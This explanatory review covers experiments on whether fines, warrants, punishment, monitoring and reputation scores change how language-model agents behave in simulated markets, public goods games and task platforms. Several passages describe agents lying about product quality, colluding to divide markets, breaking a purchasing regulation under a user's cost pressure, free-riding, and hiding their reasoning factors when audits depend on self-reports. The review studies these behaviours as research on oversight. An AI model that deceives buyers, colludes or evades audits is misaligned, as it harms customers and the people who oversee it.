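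A seller that only wanted profit would have cheated every time. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and did, so no seller lost a sale over a bad rating. With its budget of $18, a seller could earn $54 by making nine low-quality units and advertising them all as high quality, or $16 by making four high-quality units and advertising them honestly. The sellers may have cheated less often than that because their instructions said, misleadingly, that a higher rating might attract more buyers, or because their training had made them reluctant to lie. Because bad ratings didn't reduce sales, the experiment can't show whether losing sales deters cheating.

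Lei and colleagues then added a penalty that did cost money. A seller could attach a warrant to a product, backed by a deposit of $8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer who received something worse could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit. Losing the deposit turned the seller's $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss. By the deterrence condition, false claims under warrant stop being worthwhile once buyers challenge more than a quarter of them.

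False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and the net benefit to buyers almost doubled. Because buyers bought everything in both markets, the fall can't be due to customers moving to better sellers. It happened because sellers changed which goods they listed.

It is less clear that the deposit caused the drop in cheating. Warrants were optional, and goods without one sold just as easily, so a calculating seller would have kept cheating and left the warrant off. The sellers' instructions also changed with the rules, adding a worked example of what a seller loses when a buyer challenges a false claim. GPT-4o may have reacted to the example more than to any deposit it lost. The results also varied a lot between runs, and there were only five runs for each set of rules.

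The researchers went on to test the warrants under financial pressure, by posting alarming messages in a channel that the sellers shared.

| Message to sellers | False sales per run, ratings only | False sales per run, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins. Warrants had no clear effect in the price war, because the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is much smaller than the variation between runs. Oddly, every figure in the ratings-only column is far below the 45.8 that the researchers found without pressure. Those earlier runs had no shared channel, so opening the channel may have changed the sellers' behavior more than the messages did.

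Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warrants also reduced cheating when language-model sellers dealt with human buyers.

### A fine that the agent only reads about

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested twelve models that are newer than those in either marketplace but also weaker than today's strongest. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, told to watch costs, and had to recommend a printer toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week.

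The prompt also mentioned a state regulation on certified suppliers. Some versions worded it as a command, others stated that the regulation existed, and others added that compliance was optional. The researchers combined these wordings with four levels of enforcement: no mention of a fine, a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, and a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit. They roughly estimated the expected fines at $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so on average it would save money under the smallest fine and lose money under the largest.

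The table shows how often six of the models recommended a certified supplier. Each figure is based on about 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Statement, no fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
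| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

Adding a small fine to a command made no model more compliant. Five models stayed at 100% compliance, while Gemini fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma from 100% to 48%. Only GLM and Mistral Small started below 100%, and both became less compliant. The researchers compare this to the day-care fine that parents apparently treated as a price.

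A simpler explanation may be that the agent is weighing risks. An agent told only that the law requires something doesn't know the penalty for breaking the rule, which might be serious. If it is also told that the fine is small and an audit is unlikely, it can conclude that breaking the rule is worth the risk. It would then comply less often without having changed its view of what a fine means.

An earlier version of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* varied the word for the payment while keeping the amount the same. With the medium fine, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt called it a "fine", 60% for "surcharge", 48% for "penalty" and 28% for "charge". The low rate for "charge" supports the idea that the agent treats the payment as a price, but "surcharge" sounds at least as commercial and gave nearly the same rate as "fine". With 25 trials for each word, the pattern is too uneven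 to say much.

Larger fines did increase compliance in the same test. When the regulation was a plain statement, Gemini complied 10% of the time under the small fine, 66% under the medium one and 86% under the large one, roughly as the deterrence condition implies. The result in the last column of the table is harder to reconcile with that condition. When the prompt said that Gemini could use any supplier, it complied only 18% of the time, even though the expected fine was more than twice the saving.

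News about somebody else's penalty had a large effect too. When the researchers kept the small fine but added that another office of the company had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar purchase, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. A platform could therefore influence some agents by publicising the penalties it imposes. However, visible enforcement may not explain the whole effect, because the other office's fine was twice as large as the one in the prompt, and the researchers also wrote that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind.

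Pressure from the company or its employee could undo these effects. When the company's board ordered departments to minimise costs and treat fines as one cost among others, five models complied at most 4% of the time, regardless of the size of the fine. When the employee said that the certified suppliers were too slow, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the small fine. A firm instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

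The earlier version also suggested that models trained mainly for safety obey rules, while those trained mainly to complete tasks weigh the consequences. The August 2026 version drops this claim. It finds that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of a model's training predict how it will behave, so an operator has to test the model it intends to use.

Each of these agents read about a fine and made a recommendation, with at most one follow-up message, but none ever paid a fine. The study therefore measures the effect of a threat, which was large and sometimes in the wrong direction. Version C in the marketplace measured the effect of a loss that nobody pointed out, and that loss changed almost nothing.

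### Newer models and other tasks

No one appears to have repeated the four-version marketplace test on current models, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would, without help, connect a falling rating with its own claims. Two other 2026 experiments address similar questions in different settings.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. An auditor can check such a report by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes. Because checks cost money, an auditor might test only the parts that the model reports as important, which creates an incentive for the model to report none.

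Suppose two parts of a question each change the answer half of the time, so an honest agent reports an importance of 0.5 for both. The auditor can check only one part, using three trials, and the penalty is the squared difference between the reported importance and the result. Because three trials give a noisy estimate, even an honest report receives an average penalty of about 0.083. If the auditor uses the reported importances to choose which part to check, an agent that reports zero for both is not checked and receives no penalty. If the auditor picks a part at random, the average penalty is still 0.083 for the honest report but rises to 0.333 for the report of zeros.

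When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between hiding and honest reporting as the audit rule changed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that auditors keep at least a small share of checks independent of what the model reports. A marketplace that asks agents to flag their own doubtful work would face the same problem if it inspected only the work they flagged.

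Spelling out the payoffs seems to matter, because fines alone did much less in a pricing experiment. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), language-model agents set prices for two or three competing firms, and another copy of the same model acted as a warden that could fine them for keeping prices high. The fines took a few percent of the firms' profits and generally had little effect on collusion. With some instructions to the firms, they brought no improvement. Another team, cited in the paper, found larger gains in a game where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge.

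## Do sanctions change how groups of agents behave?

Sanctions can affect how agents behave even if they never receive one. An agent that sees others profit from its work without contributing has a reason to stop contributing, so sanctions that restrain a few free riders may keep everyone else cooperating. Economists study this problem with the public goods game.

### One round of the game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* uses a common version of the public goods game with four players. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4.

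Suppose A, B and C contribute all their tokens and D contributes none. The pot of 60 pays 24 tokens to each player, so A, B and C finish with 24 and D with 44. If D had contributed as well, all four would have finished with 32.

Some versions add a punishment stage, in which players see each other's contributions and can pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. If A, B and C each spend 2 tokens punishing D, D loses 18 and finishes with 26, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The punishers finish with 22 each. C would keep 24 by leaving the punishment to A and B, so players are tempted to free-ride on punishment too. If C did this, D would finish with 32, the same as if it had contributed.

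People punish anyway, and this raises contributions. Without punishment, they usually start by contributing about half of their tokens, then contribute less each round. In the human experiments that the level-k study uses as its benchmark, the average last-round contribution was 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

### The same game with language models

The level-k study, from June 2026, put groups of four agents through ten rounds of this game. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models.

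| Players | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Part of the gap between people and agents comes from the first column, where the agents' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, so punishment had less decline to prevent. None of the models could have matched the human gain of 12.2 tokens, because even the model that contributed least was still giving 8. But this doesn't explain why contributions fell.

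At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which would discourage contributing. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors, as people tend to, but its contributions still fell slightly. Rewording the punishment prompt substantially changed which agents were punished. The software recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

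The prompts may matter more than either of these. The study says it reproduces each one exactly. The prompt that asks for a contribution explains the pot and lists past contributions and earnings, but it doesn't mention punishment. Agents read about punishment only after contributing, in a separate prompt that let them punish others. If the printed prompts are complete, an agent deciding how much to contribute could not know that others might punish it. At most, it could see that it had earned less than expected in an earlier round. The experiment would then be weak evidence about whether the threat of punishment deters these models.

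### When agents can choose a group without sanctions

On open platforms, agents may be able to avoid sanctions by working elsewhere. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents running on the same model this choice in each of 15 rounds. Every agent picked one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of only one group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

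| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 92.9% by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
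| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the four models that answer directly, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. All these models date from early 2025 or before and are much less capable than today's. The researchers ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each.

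Llama's groups contributed as much as people did, and its agents almost always chose the group with sanctions. Because agents picked their own groups, this doesn't show that sanctions caused the high contributions. A model that tends to cooperate may also tend to pick the group with sanctions. GPT-4o's agents almost always picked that group too, but hardly ever punished anyone. The medium-effort o3-mini always picked it, yet contributed only about half of its tokens.

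Both groups must have received an extra 20 tokens a round, so the sanctioning group was not better paid. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the extra tokens as going to the sanctioning group's members, who could keep whatever they didn't spend on sanctions. But if only that group had received them, o1-mini could not have earned almost 40 tokens a round while choosing it only 28% of the time.

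Punishment can also reduce a group's earnings. The high-effort o3-mini agents, which punished most relative to rewards, earned 37 tokens each per round. With the same average contribution of 12.6 tokens and no punishment, they would have earned about 47.5. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

### A manager who can punish

Many platforms don't leave enforcement to the participants. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put a manager in charge of enforcement in groups of five agents. The manager saw what every agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token lowered or raised the recipient's payoff by 3. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, none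 of which is among the strongest models now.

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation. By this measure, they report that Grok cooperated in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In another experiment, letting the agents talk without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95%, so most of the improvement may have come from talking.

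Groups that mixed five of the six models allow a fairer comparison, because they could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the mix that didn't. When Qwen and Grok were both in a group without a manager, their contributions declined towards zero by the last round, but a single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing. So a manager helped mainly in groups with members that the others couldn't get to contribute.

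A manager may be able to raise cooperation without punishing anyone. When Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed four Qwen workers, cooperation was between 91% and 95%, and the results record no punishments or rewards. Qwen groups that could talk but had no manager cooperated 62% of the time. The manager's power to punish may have been enough by itself, but the workers also saw its messages and could follow its example.

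Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the punishments. In the open version, every agent saw whom the manager punished, by how much and why. In the anonymous version, a punished agent saw only that it had lost tokens. The researchers compared what agents promised to contribute with what they gave.

| Model | Promises broken, open punishment | Promises broken, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
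| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

This fits the idea that agents need to see a punishment to learn from it, but the differences are too small to rely on. The figures for open punishment come from a separate experiment, and results for the same condition varied widely between experiments. Without a manager or messages, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time in the first and 97% in the second.

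### Public rules and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used software for enforcement. In their simulated market, two firms sell the same two products, and a language-model agent runs each firm. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. In every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as their total output rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and they keep notes.

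The firms can earn more by dividing the market than by competing. In the earlier study that this experiment replicates, making a unit costs 40 or 50, depending on the firm and the product, and the price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total output of the product. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800 a round, but customers pay more and get fewer units.

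Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market. One had no rules against collusion. In another, the agents' prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. Firms faced no penalty for ignoring the notice.

The last version had public rules and penalties. A monitoring program that used no language model compared quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds. A firm that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, with a temporary suspension as the last resort. Firms could earn relief by diversifying again. In every round, each agent's prompt included the agent's own status, its rival's status and how to return to good standing.

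These fines are large compared with the gain. In the example, dividing the market adds about 356 to a firm's profit, and the lowest fine is 630. By the deterrence condition, that fine is enough if firms that divide the market are fined more than 56% of the time. At the top rate, fining them about 20% of the time is enough.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4, where 4 means the firms divided the market completely. The score was based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

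| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written rules alone | Rules with monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The two firms' agents ran on either the same model or two different ones, chosen from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave six combinations. Monitoring and fines lowered the average score in all six. Written rules alone lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

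No new firm could enter this market and neither firm could leave, apart from 12 temporary suspensions, so the improvement came from agents changing what they produced. It is harder to tell whether they were responding to the fines, because the notices also told penalised firms to diversify and avoid specialising, which is what the score measures. As in the four-version test with merchants, the researchers didn't try the notices without the penalty.

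The evidence that the penalty changed behaviour is somewhat stronger here than in the merchant test, because the written rules also prohibited specialising and had little effect. However, the notices were more specific than the written rules and changed with each firm's conduct. An agent might respond to "under review" without caring about its profits. The rules also did not deter most agents from the start, as the institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

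The score also misses one way of colluding. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of each product. The price is 70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm earns 1,500, more than under competition. The run still scores 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The monitor has a separate alarm for firms whose quantities stay close together, which might catch this. The published results don't include prices, and the fines account for some of the roughly 16% fall in total profits. The experiment therefore shows that firms stopped dividing the market, but not how much customers gained.

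### A penalty inside the training reward

Agents that learn by reinforcement can respond to a penalty without reading about it. Alqithami (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), using simulated learning agents that share resources and work together. Software records the agents' actions, checks them for patterns that break a rule, and estimates which agents are responsible. It then subtracts a penalty from those agents' rewards for the next 25 steps, in proportion to their share of the blame.

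To see what the subtraction does, suppose an agent can take 10 units of a shared resource or its fair share of 7. Training makes whichever action brings more reward more likely. With a penalty F that follows a fraction p of the larger takings, the average reward for taking 10 is 10 − pF. If x is the current probability of taking 10, a simple learning rule changes the agent's preference for it by an amount proportional to

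x(1 − x) × (10 − pF − 7)

Training pushes the agent towards taking too much when pF is less than 3, and towards taking its share when pF is more than 3. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 3. The agent doesn't have to know p or F, or even that a penalty exists, because the penalty is part of the rewards it learns from.

The factor x(1 − x) makes habits slow to change. An agent that takes 10 units 99% of the time changes about 25 times more slowly than one that does so half the time, because it rarely tries the alternative.

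A warning in a prompt can work before the agent has done anything wrong, whereas training usually takes many penalised attempts. What the agent learns in training lasts until further training changes it, so an agent that has stopped learning will keep its restraint after the penalties end but won't respond to new ones. Training also reinforces any other behaviour that reduces the penalty, so an agent may learn to avoid detection instead of obeying the rule.

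Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations, covering 324 combinations of conditions such as the number of agents, how much they could observe and how many were hostile. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the framework reduced "executed compromise", roughly the share of interactions that broke a rule, in 96% of the combinations. The median relative reduction was 11.9%, which would lower a 20% rate of rule-breaking to about 17.6%. The agents' overall welfare hardly changed.

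The effect was widespread but small, and reward penalties may not account for all of it. When an agent kept offending, the framework could install a component that blocked forbidden actions, and it could weaken communication between agents it suspected of colluding. Both can reduce rule-breaking even if the agent learns nothing. Delay may have limited what the agents learned from the penalties. With hostile agents present, the software took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation, so the penalty came long after the violation. If a learning agent discounts the future by 1% per step, a loss 71 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Smaller rewards also wouldn't stop some agents in the simulations, which were designed to cause harm whatever their reward.

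These results don't carry over directly to a marketplace of language-model agents, whose weights usually stay fixed while they work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest connecting the two approaches by using the record of sanctions from a market like theirs to train models, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Why the results conflict

The choice of model matters. Under the same rules, Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than three times as much as o1-mini, and Qwen Plus continued to break promises under conditions in which Claude kept them. But punishment didn't increase contributions at any size of Qwen 2.5, and fines reduced collusion in every combination of models in the quantity market. Both results were consistent across the models in their experiment, so differences between models can't easily explain them.

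The time horizon is a weaker explanation. In theory, agents that know when a game will end have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in earlier rounds. The largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when its prompt gave an 80% chance of another round than when it specified a fixed ten rounds. But at most settings it contributed its usual amount even when told it was the final round, and the horizon made no difference to the smaller models' contributions. The people in the comparison also played ten rounds, and punishment still worked for them. The horizon may matter more for stronger models. The level-k study cites a benchmark of 25 models that stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end.

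Who enforces the rules probably matters more. Peer punishment works among people because enough of them will give up some of their own earnings to punish free riders. Language-model agents often preferred rewarding others to punishing them, and some of the smaller models punished the most generous members of their group. A monitoring program applies the same thresholds every round and gives up nothing when it punishes. The fines that had little effect in the pricing experiment came from another language model, but they were also far smaller than those in the quantity market, so the size of the penalty may matter as much as who imposes it.

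The best-supported explanation is that agents respond to sanctions when they are told about them. In the quantity market, every decision prompt included the agent's status, the penalty and the way back to good standing. In the level-k study, the printed contribution prompts contained nothing about punishment. The merchant test also supports this explanation, since merchants that lost reputation without a specific note about it barely changed. But the quantity market and the public goods game also differ in their enforcers and incentives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of information. A researcher could test the explanation directly by repeating the Qwen experiment with one added sentence to tell agents, before they contribute, that the others may punish them afterwards.

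## Do review results change which agent gets the next task?

A review can move work to better agents even if the reviewed agent never learns of it, as long as whoever assigns the work reads the review. Many reviews never have this effect, because platforms also use reviews to improve the current job.

Suppose agent B hands in a market report without sources. A coordinating agent could send the report back, add a step in which another agent looks for sources, or give next week's report to agent A. The first two responses may fix this week's report, but only the third uses the review result to choose which agent writes the next one.

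### Rejecting work and replanning the job

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a worker agent can't declare its own task finished. The worker submits a completion claim and supporting evidence to a verifier, which can read the work but not change it. The verifier accepts the claim only if all eleven conditions hold. For example, the evidence must meet a set standard, the task must have a clear owner, and no known problem may remain open. If anything is missing or unclear, the verifier withholds acceptance. When the problem looks fixable, the system marks the claim as blocked and names an owner for the repair.

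This rule determines whether a piece of work counts, but it doesn't affect who gets the next task. Even if the verifier blocked ten claims by the same worker, that worker could still get the next task unless the part of the system that assigns tasks also read the log.

Of 1,800 checks with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in acceptance. Nguyen and Tran warn against treating this as a success rate, since almost 98% of the records came from one cluster of reports and only 17 events came from production use. They also had no comparison without the verifier, so they couldn't tell whether it improved the work.

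*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a platform for research projects, uses reviews to replan. Its audit is designed to return a score, a list of issues and a control signal for each subtask. The signal can let the work pass, give a warning, call for a human or request a new plan. A score alone could show the coordinator that something had gone wrong, but not what to do about it.

In the one case study, eight agents produced a research paper about a benchmark. During the experiments, the audit agent found that the team couldn't document the origin of some of its software and lacked evidence for its runs. It scored that subtask 0 and requested a new plan. The system then replanned the experiments instead of starting to write the paper. No human approved the change, because the user had switched on automatic approval.

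Clarus is also meant to use review results when assigning later work. After a project, it updates each agent's record using audit results and the agent's share of the credit, and these records can be used to form teams for future projects. Guo and colleagues ran only one project, so they haven't tested this part.

Reviewing a job while it is under way can also use up the resources needed to finish it. In two examples from *CUAWright* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol shared a budget of 300 steps for a computer task. In one, a critic spotted a risk, the worker changed its approach, and the result earned full marks after 129 steps, only 35 of them by the worker. In the other, repeated reviews led to no repairs, and the agents ran out of steps before submitting their work. These examples were chosen to illustrate opposite outcomes, so they don't show how often either happens.

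### How a score turns into an exclusion

To use reviews for the next assignment, a platform needs a rule that turns them into a score and another that turns scores into choices. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, updates the score like this:

rep′ = (1 − η)rep + ηs

Here rep is the old score, s is the latest review result from 0 to 1, and η is the weight of the latest review. Suppose η is 0.1, an agent's score starts at 0.90, and the platform gives work only to agents that score at least 0.80.

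| Latest review | New score | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | Yes |
| Failed (s = 0) | 0.810 | Yes |
| Failed | 0.729 | No |
| Perfect (s = 1) | 0.756 | No |
| Perfect | 0.780 | No |
| Perfect | 0.802 | Yes |

The agent loses its place only after the second failure and would need three perfect reviews to get it back. With η at 0.3, a single failure would lower its score from 0.90 to 0.63. With a large η, a failing agent is excluded sooner, but good agents are also excluded for one mistake.

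The last three rows can't happen on this platform, because an agent below the cut-off gets no work and therefore no reviews. Its score stays at 0.729 permanently, even if its operator repairs the fault the next morning.

Lock-out also excludes good agents. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its reviews and its failures are independent of each other. Two failures in a row exclude it unless its score was already above about 0.988. On average, this first happens after 110 tasks, though other sequences of failures can exclude it sooner. The cut-off eventually excludes every agent that sometimes fails, though it usually excludes the worst ones first.

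*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a simulation of Cairn, the team's rating service, where agents can look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. The researchers compared three ways of choosing a partner by how well the resulting scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used F1, which combines the share of bad agents found with the share of accusations that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

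| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only partners above a cut-off, with enough evidence | 0.07 |

The cut-off stopped suspected agents from getting work, so the evidence against them never built up. Random choice identified the bad agents best, but it also gave them the most tasks. Chard and colleagues don't compare the quality of the work under the three rules, so their results don't show that customers got worse work under the cut-off.

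Cairn also lets old evidence expire, with half of it gone after three days, so the score drifts back to 0.5, the score for no information. By Cairn's formula, an agent with ten failed reviews in quick succession has a score of about 0.18. After six days without work it has 0.37, and after twelve days 0.48. If others choose in proportion to score, the agent's chance of being picked rises over those twelve days from a fifth of that of an agent with 0.90 to about half. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, waiting doesn't help, because the score approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

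### Paying for trials

An upper-confidence-bound rule avoids permanent lock-out by giving agents credit for uncertainty. It assigns each task to the agent with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of tasks that the agent has done and N is the number that all agents have done. The second term shrinks as an agent does more tasks and slowly grows while others do them. An agent that has gone a long time without work therefore gets another trial eventually.

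Trying out both agents means giving some tasks to the weaker one. If A's work always scores 0.90 and B's always scores 0.729, the rule gives B about 32 of the first 100 tasks, 155 of the first 1,000 and 400 of the first 10,000. B's share falls from about 32% to 4%, but B never stops getting work.

The standard rule assumes that each agent's quality stays the same. If an operator repairs B after it has done 155 tasks, the old failures will keep its average down for a long time. A platform could address this by combining the uncertainty term with a score that gives more weight to recent reviews. Because the rule assumes fixed quality, it is a way to reallocate tasks to the best existing agents, not to improve them.

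### DRF, a test of reputation-based selection

*DRF* (dynamic reputation filtering; Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reputation score with an upper-confidence-bound rule. A core agent picks a team of three or five from a pool of 6, 12 or 18 agents. The team members propose solutions and rate each other's. Ratings from agents with better reputations count modestly more. Reputations range from 0 to 1, and the most trusted agent's rating counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted agent's.

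Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. If its solution scores w and reaches the threshold for the task, its reputation r rises to

r′ = r + 0.1w(1 − r)

A solution that scores 0.85 raises a reputation from 0.5 to about 0.54. A solution that scores below the threshold lowers it. The core agent then chooses its next team using reputation, price and the uncertainty term.

Two of the published formulas appear to contain mistakes. According to the text, agents lose the most reputation for the worst work, but under the printed formula an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.005 for a solution that scores 0.1 and 0.025 for one that scores 0.5. The selection formula also adds the price where it should presumably subtract it, which would favour expensive agents. The results suggest that the software worked as the text describes, but nobody could rebuild it from the formulas as printed.

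The researchers compared DRF with four other systems on short programming problems and logic puzzles. In DyLAN, agents also rate each other, and the system drops weak ones during a task. Reflexion gives agents separate roles for doing the work, evaluating it and revising it. In LLM-Debate, agents argue over the answer. CodeT doesn't select a team.

| System | Code correct, pool of 6 | Code correct, pool of 18 | Puzzles correct, pool of 6 | Puzzles correct, pool of 18 |
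|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT | 64.5% | 65.8% | – | – |
| LLM-Debate | – | – | 59.4% | 63.4% |
| Reflexion | 74.2% | 86.5% | 53.1% | 60.3% |
| DyLAN | 80.2% | 88.3% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| DRF | 84.3% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 70.5% |

At every pool size, DRF was 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than DyLAN, the closest competitor, and cost 6% to 14% less. Lou and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller gains in accuracy may be due to chance. The costs are artificial, because the researchers drew a random price for each agent and scaled the prices to lie between 0 and 1. If the prices were spread evenly over that range, a system that ignored them would pay about 0.5 on average, but the reported averages range from 0.71 to 0.91, and Lou and colleagues don't explain why.

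The design exempts an agent from further reputation checks once its reputation passes 0.9. This looks risky for an open platform because, in the model by Gatta and colleagues, the agents with the best records can have the most to gain from stealing.

### Did the agents improve?

DRF's gains almost certainly didn't come from agents responding to their scores. Every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, an older model, and the researchers set each agent's ability through its prompt. The prompt told "low" ability agents to give mostly incorrect answers and to keep strictly to that level. The published prompts don't mention reputation, so these agents also had no way of knowing that their scores had fallen.

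That leaves reallocation, perhaps helped by the agents' reviews of each other's solutions. The researchers could have separated the two by running the same system with randomly picked teams. The comparison with DyLAN partly separates them, because DyLAN also uses mutual ratings but, according to Lou and colleagues, can't keep weak agents out of later rounds.

Agents instructed to fail are unusually easy to detect, but an agent on a real platform might be excellent at spreadsheets and poor at legal research. The system in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns tasks based on an agent's reputation, how well its recorded skills fit the task, and its current workload. It updates the agent's reputation and skill record after each task.

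In a 50-round simulation with GPT-4 agents, completion rates rose and agents began to specialise. Qi and colleagues take the specialisation as a sign that their incentives encourage agents to adapt. But an assignment rule can produce specialists without changing any agent, by giving each one more of the work it has done well.

### Reviews with several measures

Su's design has a single long-lived personal agent, and its reputation score sets which model it runs on, how much computation it may use and which tools it can access. The agent needs a score of at least 0.7 to send emails and 0.8 to run code. If its score falls below one of these thresholds, it can no longer do that kind of task, but the task doesn't go to another agent.

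The review combines four measures: verified success, speed, cost and the result of an audit. An agent may easily cheat on one measure, but cheating on several at once is harder. If two independent checks each catch half of all false claims, together they miss only a quarter. Combining measures also changes what a cut-off means, because the review multiplies the four scores by default. Without weighting, an agent that scores 0.95 on every measure gets a combined score of only 0.81.

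Su tested the design on a simulated agent in runs of 3,000 tasks. The main measure was the value of successful work per unit of cost.

| Version | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16.67 |
| Review uses success only | 16.75 |
| Permissions fixed at a middle level | 8.66 |
| No choice of model and resources for each task | 3.56 |

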